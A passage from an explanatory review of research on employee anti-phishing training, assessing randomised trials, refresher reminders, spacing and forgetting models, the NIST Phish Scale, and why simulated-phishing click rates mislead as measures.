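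The first email caught 60% of staff. Of these, 34% of those who received a lesson clicked on the second email, against 36% of those who received only the notice. The wording of the lessons made no significant difference either. The comparison is imprecise, as it was at the financial technology firm. With groups of 640 and 173 people, the true effect of adding a lesson could be anything from about eleven points fewer clicks to six points more.

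Staff's earlier clicks were a better predictor of their later clicks. Of those who clicked on both of the first two emails, 52% clicked on the third, compared with 25% of those who clicked on neither. Over the whole trial, 11% of staff clicked every time and 22% never did.

The trials used different control groups. The hospital's error page didn't reveal the test, so the 1.7 points include any benefit from simply being caught. Caputo and colleagues measured what a lesson adds for people who already know they have been caught, and found no clear benefit. Both results would make sense if most of the small gain at the hospital came from people learning that they had failed a test, rather than from the teaching. Ho and colleagues suspect this, because most people in their trial left the page too soon to learn anything more.

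### Why people learn so little from the page

The trained groups at the hospital failed 15,332 simulations, and each failure opened a lesson. Depending on the type of lesson, 37% to 51% of visits lasted zero seconds. Browser add-ons that block the timer may have caused some of these zeros, but they can hardly explain why the other visits were so short or why people finished so few lessons. Over half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and only 5.5% lasted longer than 90 seconds. People completed 24% of the lessons, or about 3,700. These groups received roughly 120,000 emails, so they completed about three lessons for every hundred emails.

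Fatigue doesn't seem to be the cause, because people completed 23% of the lessons they saw for the first time and 24% of the later ones. Ho and colleagues think staff treat security as secondary to the work they are doing when the lesson appears.

Caputo and colleagues found another reason. Some staff mistook the training page for part of the attack and closed it. One told the security office that they had followed the link "like an idiot" and then shut down the browser through the Task Manager. This was a sensible reaction, since a careful employee should close an unexpected page that opens after they click a suspicious link.

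The page stayed open for a median of 27 to 38 seconds, depending on the group. By Caputo and colleagues' timings, reading all of it took more than a minute, and anyone who left within 16 seconds could only have seen the headings. In interviews, most people said they preferred this kind of lesson to their yearly course, but admitted skimming or ignoring much of the text.

Even if everyone who clicked read the page, the method would still miss most of the staff. In a typical month at the hospital, about one person in ten clicked, and the other nine received no lesson. Some of those who didn't click still needed training, since hundreds of employees avoided the first seven emails and then clicked on the eighth. Whether someone gets a lesson depends as much on which email they receive as on what they need to learn.

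### Would it help to make people finish?

If the problem is that people don't finish the lesson, an obvious remedy is to require them to, and the hospital data seem to offer some support. Among staff who received question-and-answer lessons, those who had completed at least one had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who hadn't (odds ratio 0.809, interval 0.730 to 0.896). But among staff who received text lessons, each additional lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing (1.185, interval 1.110 to 1.266).

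A selection effect could explain the first of these results, because nobody was assigned to finish the lesson. The button that marks a question-and-answer lesson as complete appears only after the last question, and people who stop work to answer every question may well have been more careful with their email already.

Ho and colleagues reply that people who chose to finish a text lesson should also have clicked less afterwards, and they did not. The odds ratio for having completed at least one text lesson was 1.059, with an interval that includes 1. But this reply assumes that the same sort of person finishes both kinds of lesson. Readers can finish a text lesson just by scrolling down and pressing a button, so finishing one is much weaker evidence of conscientiousness than finishing a question-and-answer lesson. People completed the general text lesson twice as often as the general question-and-answer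 lesson.

The apparent harm from text lessons is open to a similar objection. Only someone who keeps failing can complete several lessons, and the same problem affects the university logs that Hydari and colleagues analysed. The hospital model adjusts for the number of earlier failures, but this is only a rough measure of how prone someone is to clicking. People who press "acknowledge" on every page may also press whatever an email asks them to. However, Ho and colleagues point out that repeated question-and-answer lessons were not associated with more clicking, and suggest that the text itself may be the cause.

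Comparing the randomised groups is a fairer test, because chance alone decided who got which kind of lesson. If text lessons made people worse and question-and-answer lessons made them better, the text groups should have clicked more often. But averaged over the ten lures, the two text groups clicked on 12.1% of emails and the two question-and-answer groups on 12.0%. So few people finished a lesson that this comparison could miss a modest benefit from the questions. The text groups still clicked less than the control group, which is evidence against text lessons doing harm overall.

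Rozema and Davis's trial is better evidence on the effect of finishing, because the firm made the training compulsory and the results cover only staff who completed it. Staff who watched the videos and then did the exercises clicked on 10.4% of emails, against 10.6% for those who only watched the videos. If finishing interactive exercises cut the odds of clicking by 19%, the first figure should have been about 8.8%. With some 6,000 people in each group, the margin of error is only about 1.1 points either way, so the trial would have detected an effect of that size. The exercises came before the test email rather than straight after a mistake, and the firm's staff may differ from hospital staff. Even so, the result suggests that much of the 19% is a selection effect.

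Gordon, Wright and colleagues (2019) studied compulsory training at an American healthcare organisation in *Evaluation of a mandatory phishing training program*. As Ho and colleagues describe the study, employees who had failed five or more phishing simulations within two years received an email requiring them to take an intensive course, separate from the simulations. They still failed more often than other staff in the next five simulations.

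This shows that the course didn't turn habitual clickers into average employees. It doesn't show that the course had no effect, because the comparison is with people who had clicked less to begin with. A before-and-after comparison would probably overstate the effect, because people who qualify by failing five times have partly been unlucky and would probably fail less often afterwards even without a course. To measure the effect, the employer would have to train a random half of the habitual clickers and compare them with the other half.

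Ho and colleagues also report that the later Swiss trial found no improvement from making lessons compulsory or offering rewards. They add that people may complete a compulsory lesson without thinking about it, as they may already do with the annual course.

### How much a null result rules out

A null result is an effect that researchers can't distinguish from zero. The table compares the four randomised trials. Its rows for Caputo and colleagues cover only the second email, and only people who had clicked on the first. The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.

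| Trial | What the comparison group got | Trained staff who clicked | Comparison group who clicked | Difference | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | An error page | 12.0% | 13.8% | 1.7 points lower | Very unlikely |
| Lain and colleagues | No lesson page | 6.1% | 5.2% | 0.9 points higher | Very unlikely |
| Caputo and colleagues | A notice but no lesson | 33.9% | 36.4% | 2.5 points lower | Yes |
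| Rozema and Davis | The course after the trial | 10.5% | 9.8% | 0.7 points higher | Yes |

Only the last two are null results, and neither contradicts the hospital trial, because a reduction of 1.7 points is well within the margin of error of both. The title *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* is therefore stronger than the evidence behind it. The hospital trial has been misread in the same way. In a summary printed by the conference that published it, reviewers wrote that embedded training had no significant effect, but the effect was small and statistically significant.

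None of the trials found that training reduced click rates by more than a few percentage points, and the two largest found effects in opposite directions. Lessons of this kind, delivered this way, seem to change very little about how often people click, and the trials rule out benefits large enough to justify relying on training as a main defence.

These trials don't rule out that better training could work. Ho and colleagues mention live instruction tailored to what each person has misunderstood, which none of the trials tested. Hydari and colleagues review a more hopeful field experiment by Jensen, Dinger and colleagues (2017), with 355 students and staff of a university. It compared the usual list of rules with training in mindfulness, which asks people to pause and pay attention before they act. Ten days later, 7.5% of the mindfulness group gave up their credentials to a simulated phishing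 email, against 13.4% of those who had learned more rules. But the gap comes to about ten people at most, and ten days is too short to show whether the habit lasts.

Training may have benefits that click rates don't measure. The hospital didn't study whether its lessons made people report phishing faster, because staff had several ways to report it. A course may also be the only place where new employees learn whom to call after a mistake.

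Judged by clicks alone, training gave little protection even in the favourable result, because about 12% of the trained staff still clicked on the average email and an attacker may need only one click.

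## What reminders restore, and how often they are worth giving

A reminder can restore knowledge that staff have lost, or it can prompt them to think of something they still know. Quizzes can detect restored knowledge, but the prompting effect appears only in how people handle their ordinary mail. The evidence for the prompting effect is somewhat stronger.

### Ten minutes of revision after six months

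When quiz scores at the German state office were no longer significantly better than before the tutorial, Reinheimer and colleagues gave each of four new groups a different reminder. One group read an illustrated text, and another watched a video that presented the same content as a story. A third clicked through two sample phishing emails, in which red dots revealed an explanation of each suspicious part. The fourth read a short text with only the rules for spotting phishing. Participants typically spent nearly ten minutes on the illustrated text or the video, seven on the examples and three on the short text. Everyone then took the quiz in the same sitting.

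The last column of the table gives the share of the tutorial's original gain that each group showed. Average sensitivity (d′) was 1.11 before the tutorial and 2.13 right after it.

| Reminder at six months | People | Mean d′ | Share of the original gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 1.45 | 33% |
| Video | 35 | 1.80 | 68% |
| Interactive examples | 43 | 1.73 | 61% |
| Text | 31 | 1.61 | 49% |
| Short text | 32 | 1.56 | 44% |

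On these averages, the video restored about half of what staff had lost since the tutorial. But Reinheimer and colleagues tested each group against people who had not yet taken the tutorial, so a significant result means only that a tutorial plus a reminder beats no training. To learn what the reminder added, we need to compare the reminder groups with the 37 people who got no reminder. The video group's average was 0.35 higher than theirs, with a margin of error of nearly 0.6 either way. Pooling all four reminder groups gives a difference of 0.23, with a margin of about 0.4. A benefit of that size is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it.

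The ranking of the four reminders is even weaker. Reinheimer and colleagues judged the text effective (p = 0.005) but not the short text (p = 0.075), although the two averages differ by only 0.05 and the groups are almost the same size. The published averages imply a p-value of about 0.05 for the text, so the 0.005 may be an error. One of their tables also swaps the scores of the video and the interactive examples.

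As a side effect, the group given interactive examples leaned clearly towards calling emails phishing, with a response criterion of −0.43. Together with the group's sensitivity, this corresponds to catching about nine in ten phishing emails and rejecting about a third of genuine ones. The group without a reminder caught about three quarters of phishing emails and rejected about a quarter of genuine ones.

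Reinheimer and colleagues invited three of the reminded groups back after another six months, leaving out the short-text group. They could follow only people who entered the same self-chosen code both times, which left 17 for the video, 17 for the text and 12 for the interactive examples. These groups scored 1.77, 1.93 and 1.96, compared with 1.55 for a separate group of 36 who had never had a reminder. The researchers concluded that the video and the examples work for at least six months, and that staff might not need another refresher after that.

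Twelve people are too few to support this. The margin of error around their 1.96 runs from about 1.1, the score of people who had not yet taken the tutorial, to 2.8. The text and interactive groups also scored higher six months after the reminder than they had a few minutes after it. People rarely get better at a skill without practising it, so those who came back and remembered their code were probably keener than the rest. When Reinheimer and colleagues dropped the requirement for matching codes, the averages fell to 1.73 for the video, 1.69 for the examples and 1.54 for the text. The text average was no better than the 1.55 of people with no reminder.

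The paper is also inconsistent about the text reminder. The results section gives its twelve-month score as 1.93 and significant, a table gives 1.86, and the discussion describes it as "not being significantly better" than before the tutorial. The state office chose to send the video and the interactive examples to all staff every six months. That policy is cheap and sensible, but the data did not rule out using the text or a different interval.

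### A short video on its own

The same research group tested whether a video can work without a long course before it. Berens, Mossano and Volkamer (2023), in *Taking 5 minutes protects you for 5 months*, recruited people in Germany through an online panel and randomly chose half to watch a five-minute video about checking web addresses. Everyone judged sixteen emails, eight of them phishing, and had to move the mouse over a link to see where it led. The address appeared in the corner of the window, as in many browsers, and for half of the participants it also appeared next to the link, as in Outlook.

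| Where the address appeared | Video | People | Phishing caught at first | Five months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the link | Yes | 15 | 89.3% | 82.0% |
| Next to the link | No | 20 | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Corner only | Yes | 24 | 81.2% | 60.4% |
| Corner only | No | 20 | 49.5% | 46.0% |

Averaged over the two displays, the lead of people who had seen the video shrank from 29 percentage points to 17, about 59% of its original size. The claim in the title rests on the 15 people in the first row, because the lead in the other display group was no longer statistically significant. With groups this small, a real lead of 14 points could easily fail to reach significance, so the result doesn't show that the video had stopped working there.

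The first row probably overstates the video's benefit. Of the 193 people who finished the first part, only 82 came back. Viewers also had to answer three of four questions about the video correctly to stay in the study, and nobody else had to pass such a test. Finally, 14 of the 15 people in that row were men, who did better than women in the groups without a video. With the same proportion of men, the comparison group would have caught about 70% at first instead of 63.5%, cutting the video group's lead by roughly six points.

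People again forgot how to spot small misspellings in an address. Five months after the video, the 15 people caught 57% of these emails and at least 90% of every other kind. Berens and colleagues therefore recommend that refreshers concentrate on misspellings. This would make them shorter, but some viewers in both groups missed these emails even minutes after the video. People with no training caught 14 percentage points more phishing when the address appeared next to the link, as much as the video still gave the corner-only group after five months.

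### Reminding people to pay attention

Staff may also fail a phishing test because they aren't thinking about phishing when the email arrives. In their Swiss trial, Lain and colleagues tried to separate this from a lack of knowledge. Each employee received three simulated phishing emails over six weeks in 2021, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The researchers randomly assigned employees to nine groups that differed in what happened after someone entered a password on the fake login page.

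Some employees saw a lesson page as soon as they made a mistake. Others got an email about the mistake the next morning, with a link to the same lesson. A third group got no lesson, but the IT department wrote to them the next morning, copying in their managers, to warn that another failure would mean compulsory training. The control group heard nothing.

The table covers only people who entered a password at least once. This doesn't bias the comparison, because the five groups differed only in what happened after someone failed.

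| After a failure | People who failed at least once | Entered a password again | Clicked on two or more emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 127 | 31.5% | 52.0% |
| Lesson at once | 151 | 21.9% | 45.7% |
| Lesson the next day | 146 | 13.7% | 37.0% |
| Warning only | 136 | 15.4% | 33.1% |
| Lesson at once and warning | 143 | 14.0% | 37.1% |

The warning, a threat that taught nothing about spotting phishing, halved the share who entered a password again. It reduced clicks significantly more than the immediate lesson did, and adding the lesson to the warning made no detectable difference. These results suggest that the lesson's content didn't matter. Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works by reminding people to be vigilant.

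Their interviews with 25 employees, 20 of whom had failed at least two of the three tests, fit this explanation. Nearly all of these 20 remembered the lesson page, and nearly all had closed it without reading it, because they were busy or had realized at once that it was a test. The few who did read it already knew the rules, yet they had fallen for all three emails. Several said the reminder was what helped, and one said "the effectiveness lies in the repetition". The interviewees were volunteers from about 200 people invited, so they may have had a better opinion of the tests than their colleagues did.

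However, nobody in the trial received a plain reminder. The warning came with a threat and a copy to the manager, so fear or embarrassment could have produced the whole effect. In the trial by Caputo and colleagues, the control group received only a neutral notice about the test and clicked about as often afterwards as people who also got a lesson. Together, the two trials are good evidence that the lesson adds little, but weaker evidence that a friendly reminder would work as well as a threat.

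The next-day lesson did best on passwords, but Lain and colleagues treat it as equal to the immediate one because the difference was not statistically significant. The two lessons also differed in more than their timing. The paper describes the next-day lesson in one place as enforced by supervisors within seven days and in another as an invitation. If supervisors did enforce it, their pressure could explain the result.

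Lain and colleagues based their finding that compulsory training doesn't help on people in the warning group who had failed two tests and therefore had to do the training. There were only 21 of them, and two failed all three tests, compared with 10 of the 40 people in the control group who failed at least two. With numbers this small, only a very large benefit would have been detectable. Some of the 21 also failed for the second time on the last email, so they had no later test on which to improve.

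The evidence that rewards fail is better, because everyone in the reward groups received the offer. The company promised a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email. Among people offered only the reward, 123 of 480 entered a password at least once, compared with 127 of 510 in the control group, and they did not report more emails than the control group did. Few interviewees remembered the offer, and some disliked being rewarded for doing their duty. A larger prize might have a different effect.

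The halving of repeat failures applies only to the quarter of staff who failed at all, so its overall effect is small. Across all three emails, the control group entered 11.6 passwords per hundred emails, the warning group 10.0 and the next-day group 10.4. The group with the immediate lesson entered 12.3, because by chance more of its members failed initially. Even the best of these methods prevented only one or two failures per hundred emails, about as many as the lessons at UC San Diego Health.

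The trial ran for only six weeks, so it doesn't show how long the vigilance lasts. Lain and colleagues note that earlier trials which found no benefit sent their emails further apart, and suggest that the effect had worn off before the next test. That would explain why the trials disagree, but Lain and colleagues did not vary the interval.

### When to repeat a lesson

People remember more if they spread their study over time than if they do it all at once. This spacing effect is one of the best-documented findings about memory. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks*, found 839 measurements of it in 317 experiments. But very few of those experiments tested memory more than a week after the last session, so they are little help in planning a year of reminders.

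Some of the same researchers then ran an experiment on that scale. Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, taught 1,354 people 32 obscure facts, such as which European country eats the most spicy Mexican food (Norway). Participants practised until they got every fact right once. After a gap of three minutes to 105 days, they reviewed all the facts twice. They took the final test 7, 35, 70 or 350 days after the review. Everyone did the same amount of review, so any difference in the final scores came from the timing.

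The best gap between learning something and reviewing it depends on how long the memory has to last. Of the gaps tested, one day was best for a test a week after the review, and 11, 21 and 21 days were best for tests after 35, 70 and 350 days. At 350 days, people who had waited three weeks before reviewing recalled 77% more than people who had reviewed immediately. The best gap grows more slowly than the delay before the test, falling from about 40% of a one-week delay to less than 10% of a one-year delay.

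For a course that has to last a year, this suggests a first repeat after about a month, much earlier than the six months that the phishing researchers recommend. But an employee needs the skill every day of the year, while the experiment tested memory on a single day. Recalling a trivia answer is also a different task from noticing a suspicious email. And repeating the training too late seems to do less harm than repeating it too early. A smaller laboratory study by the same group tested people six months after the review. A one-month gap before the review was best, shorter gaps were much worse and longer ones were only slightly worse.

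### The arithmetic of frequency

Suppose that training produces some gain on the first day and that the gain then fades exponentially, losing the same proportion every month. The speed of fading can be expressed as a time constant, τ (the Greek letter tau), which is the time the gain takes to fall to 37% of its starting value. After t months, the share left is e^(−t/τ). If the employer repeats the training every T months and each repeat restores the gain in full, we get the average level over the whole interval by adding up the share left at each moment and dividing by T:

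average share of the gain = (τ/T) × (1 − e^(−T/τ))

A τ of 5.5 months roughly fits the first eight months of results from the state office, where the gain halved about every four months. With yearly training, T/τ is 12 ÷ 5.5 = 2.18, and e^(−2.18) is 0.11. The average gain over the year is therefore (1 − 0.11) ÷ 2.18, or 41% of the initial gain, and 11% is left just before the next course.

Other studies found slower fading. The 59% that remained five months after the short video implies a τ of about 9.5 months. Students kept 86% five months after taking the online course that Berens and colleagues tested in 2022, which implies a τ of about 34 months.

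| Training repeated | Average if τ = 5.5 months | Average if τ = 9.5 months | Average if τ = 34 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 41% | 57% | 84% |
| Every six months | 61% | 74% | 92% |
| Every three months | 77% | 86% | 96% |
| Every month | 91% | 95% | 99% |

Each extra session adds less than the one before. In the first column, going from one session a year to two adds 20 points. Going from two to four adds 16, or eight per extra session, and going from four to twelve adds 14, or less than two per extra session. If the skill fades as slowly as it did among the students, even the second session adds only eight points. The case for frequent refreshers therefore depends heavily on τ, and estimates of τ from the quiz studies differ by a factor of six.

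The table also assumes that each repeat brings people back to the level they reached on the first day, which the reminders at the state office didn't do. If a video at six months lifts staff from 34% to 68% of the original gain, the average over the year rises from 41% to about 51%, not to the 61% in the table. That could still be worthwhile, since the video takes each employee ten minutes and the tutorial takes three or four hours.

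### Why frequency can't rescue a weak lesson

These percentages are an illustration based on quiz data, and they are shares of an initial gain that may be small at work. Suppose a course cuts clicks by two percentage points on the day staff take it. With a τ of 5.5 months, yearly training would prevent an average of 0.8 clicks per hundred emails and monthly training 1.8. The employer would pay for eleven more sessions per employee each year to prevent one more click per hundred emails.

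UC San Diego Health ran simulations monthly, close to this schedule, but its lessons cut clicks by only 1.7 points. If a monthly schedule keeps 91% of the gain, as in the table, the gain with no forgetting would have been about 1.9 points, or 0.2 more. More frequent tests could have shown the lesson to more people, since each email catches some who hadn't been caught before, but few of them would have read it.

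None of these trials compared one frequency with another. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) covers monthly simulations throughout 2024, with more than 13,000 emails in all and a follow-up message to anyone who failed. The whole workforce was on the same schedule, so the study can't show whether monthly tests work better than quarterly ones. The baseline was a single round in January with its own email templates, so the study also can't show whether a later fall in failures came from the lessons or from easier emails.

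Testing more often could also do harm. Hydari and colleagues conclude from their university's logs that repeat clicking depends partly on the order of the simulations and the kind of persuasion each email uses. They warn that testing more without teaching better may make the problem worse. They inferred this from click records, not from an experiment on frequency, but it is a reason not to assume that extra tests are harmless.

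If reminding people works, an employer doesn't need to trick them first. Lain and colleagues suggest replacing some surprise tests with drills, in which an email announces that it is a phishing exercise and asks the reader to act, such as by reporting it. A drill would reach everyone who opens their mail, not only those who fall for a lure. Their trial did not include a drill, so its effect on how people respond to the next real phishing email is unknown.

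## Why click rates mislead, and what to measure instead

The click rate, which employers usually use to judge a schedule of reminders, often depends more on the email than on the training. At UC San Diego Health, 30.8% clicked on an email about holiday policy and 1.8% on one about an Outlook password. An employer that sent the first in January and the second in December could report a 94% fall in clicking even if nobody had learned anything. If it sent them in the opposite order, clicking would seem to have risen seventeenfold.

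Click rates also vary widely outside the hospital. Slides from NIST, the US standards institute, list rates from 3.2% to 49.3%. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, a year-long study by Tóth and colleagues, 36.0% of recipients clicked on a fake notification from the project-tracking software Jira, and nobody clicked on a fake DHL delivery notice. An email's topic is a poor guide to how many people will click. Ho and colleagues used two emails about staff benefits, and 7.6% of recipients clicked on the one about the yearly enrolment period, a quarter of the rate for the one about holiday.

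### Rating how hard an email is to spot

NIST researchers developed the Phish Scale so that employers could account for how hard a phishing email is to detect when they interpret its click rate. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains that a rater scores the email on two things.

The first is the number of cues, which are features that might give the email away. The guide lists 23 kinds, including spelling mistakes, links whose text hides the real address, missing logos, time pressure, generic greetings and offers that are too good to be true. The rater counts every instance, so five spelling mistakes count as five cues. An email with 1 to 8 cues has "few", one with 9 to 14 has "some", and one with 15 or more has "many".

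The second is premise alignment, or how well the story fits the recipients' work. The rater gives 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 points for each of five elements: whether the email imitates a workplace process, whether it is relevant to the recipients' jobs, whether it fits current events, whether it makes people worry about not clicking, and whether staff have had training or warnings about this kind of email. The fifth score counts against the others:

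premise alignment = process + relevance + events + worry − training

The score ranges from −8 to 32. A score of 10 or less is weak, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong. The rater then looks up the difficulty in a table.

| | Strong alignment | Medium alignment | Weak alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| Some cues | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
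| Many cues | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

Suppose an employer plans a fake December email from the personnel department about unused holiday. The rater gives it 6 for process, 8 for relevance, 6 for events and 4 for worry, then takes off 4 because staff have had some training. With ten cues and a total of 20, the email is very difficult.

The employer then runs a course on fake personnel emails. The rater subtracts 8 instead of 4, so the total falls to 16 and the same email is rated moderately difficult. An employer that wants emails with the same difficulty rating before and after the course would have to send a more deceptive one afterwards, which would hide some of the course's benefit. To compare click rates over time, the rater should leave the training score unchanged.

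### How well the ratings predict clicks

The ratings worked reasonably well in the financial technology firm that Rozema and Davis studied. Two members of the security staff rated each of 19 emails, and a third helped to settle disagreements. People clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. The eight-point gap between easy and hard emails is several times larger than the 1.7-point improvement from lessons at the hospital. Rozema and Davis warn that an employer with a target click rate of around 2% could meet it by sending easy emails.

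The difficulty ratings predicted clicks less well in *Different Seas, Different Phishes* (Braun, Hörnemann and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 68,742 emails from 96 campaigns at 36 organisations, mostly in German-speaking countries. From the least to the most difficult of the four levels, recipients clicked on 8%, 9%, 7% and 11% of the emails. But one organisation received more than half of the moderately difficult emails, and its staff clicked less in the later campaigns. If every campaign counts equally, the click rates are 6.5%, 6.9%, 11.8% and 14.8%, rising with difficulty as the scale predicts.

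Braun and colleagues conclude that other features matter more than difficulty, especially the story in the email. Emails about a compromised account caught 3% of recipients, while "don't miss out" emails, with offers such as a discount, caught 12%. This comparison has the same weakness. One campaign sent 14,182 emails to a single organisation, and it must be in the "don't miss out" category because no other category is large enough. The 12% therefore mostly reflects how one workforce reacted to one email.

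Raters also disagree. Two of Braun's team rated the campaigns independently and reached an agreement score of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The scale seems good enough to sort emails into rough classes and keep an employer from mixing easy and hard ones. It isn't precise enough to show whether a fall in click rate from 12% to 9% came from a change in the staff or in the emails. It may also become less useful because, as Rozema and Davis point out, phishing emails written with AI often lack the mistakes that raters count.

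Sutter et al. (2022) used the responses of more than 31,000 people to 144 simulated attacks to model how users would perceive an email. Few employers have that much data, but any employer can measure an email's difficulty directly by sending it to a random group of untrained staff on the same day that trained staff receive it.

### What a low click rate can hide

The click rate counts everyone who doesn't click as a success, including people who never saw the email. Braun and colleagues recorded that recipients opened only 29% of the emails.

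| Story | Opened | Clicked, as a share of emails delivered | Clicked, as a share of emails opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A work process needs attention | 34% | 7.8% | 23% |
| A file or work ticket, with no details | 15% | 8.0% | 55% |

The two emails had almost the same click rate, but the second seems to have been far more convincing to those who read it. An employer looking only at clicks would rate them equally dangerous.

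Dividing clicks by openings is not a reliable fix, because simulation software can miscount openings. It usually detects an opening when the mail program loads a tiny image in the email, but many programs block images, and some security tools load them before anyone has read the message. In one set of campaigns, Braun and colleagues recorded 260 openings and 222 clicks. These counts imply that 85% of the people who opened the emails clicked on the link, which is implausibly high. Mail programs probably blocked the images, so the software detected few of the readers who didn't click.

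Absence has a similar effect. Tóth and colleagues found the lowest monthly rate, 2.8%, in August, when the companies require staff to take leave and the offices were nearly empty for a week. If an employer sends test emails to trained and untrained staff on the same days, about the same share of each group will be away, so the comparison remains fair.

Click rates also depend on the type of test. In Braun's data, people clicked on about 10% of emails in campaigns that only counted clicks, but on 5.5% where the link led to a page that asked for data such as a password. Braun and colleagues think this is because emails of the second kind often warn of something frightening, which makes readers more careful. Of those who clicked through to such a page, 43% entered data. An employer that switched from the first kind of test to the second might nearly halve its click rate without any training.

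A single test also makes a workforce look safer than it is. At the hospital, 9.7% of staff clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth month. If the same people had fallen for every email, that total could not have risen much above 31%, the click rate for the most tempting email. If everyone had been equally likely to click, it would have reached about 65%. The actual figure is closer to this, so a list of people who failed one test leaves out most of those who will fail later.

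Finally, if one person recognises a test and tells the rest of the office, fewer colleagues will click, though none of them has become better at spotting phishing. Tóth and colleagues tried to prevent this by randomly dividing staff into 30 groups, so that people in the same department were less likely to get the same email together, and by varying when the emails arrived. Trained staff may also warn colleagues in the control group, which can make the training look useless.

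### What click records show about lessons

Employers often want to know whether people who got a lesson after clicking went on to improve. Their records can't show this directly, because only people who click get the lesson, and they may already be more likely to click than others. Hydari and colleagues tried to remove this selection effect from their university's records, in which people who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for the others.

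One way to allow for differences between people is to compare each person with their own average. When Hydari and colleagues did this, clicking and seeing the lesson appeared to cut the chance of clicking on the next email by 8.8 percentage points. They reject the result as a known statistical error, which can make lessons appear to work even when they teach nothing. Suppose an employee clicks on exactly two of ten emails at random. If they clicked on a given email, they clicked on only one of the other nine, a rate of 11%. If they ignored it, they clicked on two of the other nine, a rate of 22%.

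Hydari and colleagues therefore used two other corrections. The first weights each record based on the person's history, such as earlier clicks and reports and the time since the last test. A click counts for less if the person has often clicked before and for more if they have never clicked. After weighting, the people who clicked have similar histories to the people who didn't, roughly as if chance had decided who clicked.

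The second correction accounts for lasting differences between people, such as whether their job involves opening many attachments. The records don't include how prone each person is to clicking, so the model estimates it from information such as their department and whether they clicked on their first test.

| Correction | Apparent effect on the chance of clicking on the next email |
|---|---|
| Neither | 11.6 points higher |
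| History only | 9.8 points higher |
| Lasting differences only | 1.4 points higher |
| Both | 7.1 points higher |

Hydari and colleagues take 1.4 and 7.1 points as the lower and upper limits of the true effect. The estimate with both corrections is larger than the one with only the second because it doesn't allow for lasting differences between people that the clues miss. Standard software can't combine that allowance with the weights. The main estimate is 7.1, but the truth is probably nearer to 1.4, because a person's department and a single test result are poor predictors of how prone they are to clicking. Hydari and colleagues calculate that lasting differences may account for 85% to 90% of the apparent effect.

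Neither number measures the effect of the lesson alone. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson page, so there was no comparison group that clicked without seeing one. The hospital trial had such a group, whose members saw an error page instead.

The design of the page seemed to matter. When the page had none of the features the researchers looked for, a click raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 6.2 percentage points. The effect fell to 1.3 points if the page explained how the email had played on the reader's emotions or mental shortcuts, and to 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, if it also urged people to report suspicious emails. Marking the warning signs in a copy of the email made people slightly more likely to click on the next one.

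These results are promising but weak, because the university didn't assign pages at random. Each campaign had one email and one page, and every email whose page discussed emotions also appealed to curiosity. People who fell for curiosity emails were less likely to click again anyway, so the emails may explain part of the improvement. Every page that discussed emotions also had a marked copy of the email, so the 1.3 and 0.1 are the model's predictions for pages that nobody saw. An employer could test whether the pages caused the improvement by randomly showing different pages to people who click on the same email.

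The choice of emails also affects how many people click repeatedly. After a click, the chance of clicking in the next email rose by 4.1 percentage points if the two emails shared no persuasive tactics, such as urgency or an appeal to authority, and by 11.1 points if they used exactly the same ones. An employer that sends several similar emails in a row will find more "repeat clickers" than one that varies them.

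### Large gains without an untrained group

Several studies report much larger benefits than the randomised trials did. Tóth and colleagues tested some 1,300 employees at 20 companies in the same corporate group, and anyone who failed had to complete a short course. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year, and the researchers credit the training with roughly halving it within six months.

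But every group received the training, and the only baseline was January, when the test emails were different. The share of recipients who fell for an email ranged from 0% to 36%, so changing a few of the emails could halve the overall rate.

The researchers also point out that about 70% of those who failed once did not fail again, and see this as proof that immediate feedback works. Chance could produce a similar pattern. Staff each received about ten tests and failed 5.1% of them. If everyone had the same 5.1% chance of failing each test and nobody learned anything, 59% would never fail, 32% would fail once and 9% more than once, so about 78% of those who failed would fail only once. The figure in the study is lower, as we would expect if some people are more prone to clicking than others.

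Hillman, Harel and Toch (*Evaluating Organizational Phishing Awareness Training on an Enterprise Scale*, 2023) sent three simulated phishing emails to staff at an Israeli financial institution with about 5,000 employees. They call this a controlled experiment. Ho and colleagues say that the failure rate fell over time, but that the study had no true control group, so less convincing emails could explain the fall.

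Siadati and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Embedded Phishing Exercises*, controlled better for how hard the emails were to spot. According to Ho and colleagues, each of 19,000 employees received a random selection from 26 lures over eight months, so the emails should have been about equally hard each month. A statistical model suggested that lessons helped people recognise persuasive attacks. This is better evidence than a falling click rate. But the lessons were not assigned at random, so the result depends on how well the model separates the effect of a lesson from the differences between people who click and people who don't.

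Companies that sell training report the largest gains. KnowBe4, which supplied the hospital's annual course, claims that in organisations without training, often 30% or more of users are likely to click, and that this often falls to around 5% within a year of training and frequent tests. That 25-point fall is about fifteen times the gain measured in the hospital trial.

The company took these figures from its own customers. Customers who buy training after a bad test result would probably do better next time anyway, and those who drop out during the year are unlikely to appear in the final figure. Staff may also learn to recognise the company's tests without getting better at spotting real attacks. The starting rate is also suspiciously high. Braun and colleagues found an average click rate of 9% across their 36 organisations, while the training companies they looked at reported more than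 30%. They suspect that these companies tend to report high numbers because they help to sell training.

Pooling many studies doesn't solve these problems, because an average of badly designed studies is still unreliable. The meta-analysis by Prümmer's group found much larger gains in knowledge and attitudes than in behaviour, so averaging all three would overstate how much training changes behaviour. Even the figure for behaviour may be too high, because some studies just asked people what they did.

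### Measures that hold up

The most reliable measure is the difference in click rate between trained staff and a randomly chosen control group whose training the employer postpones, as long as both groups get the same emails at the same times.

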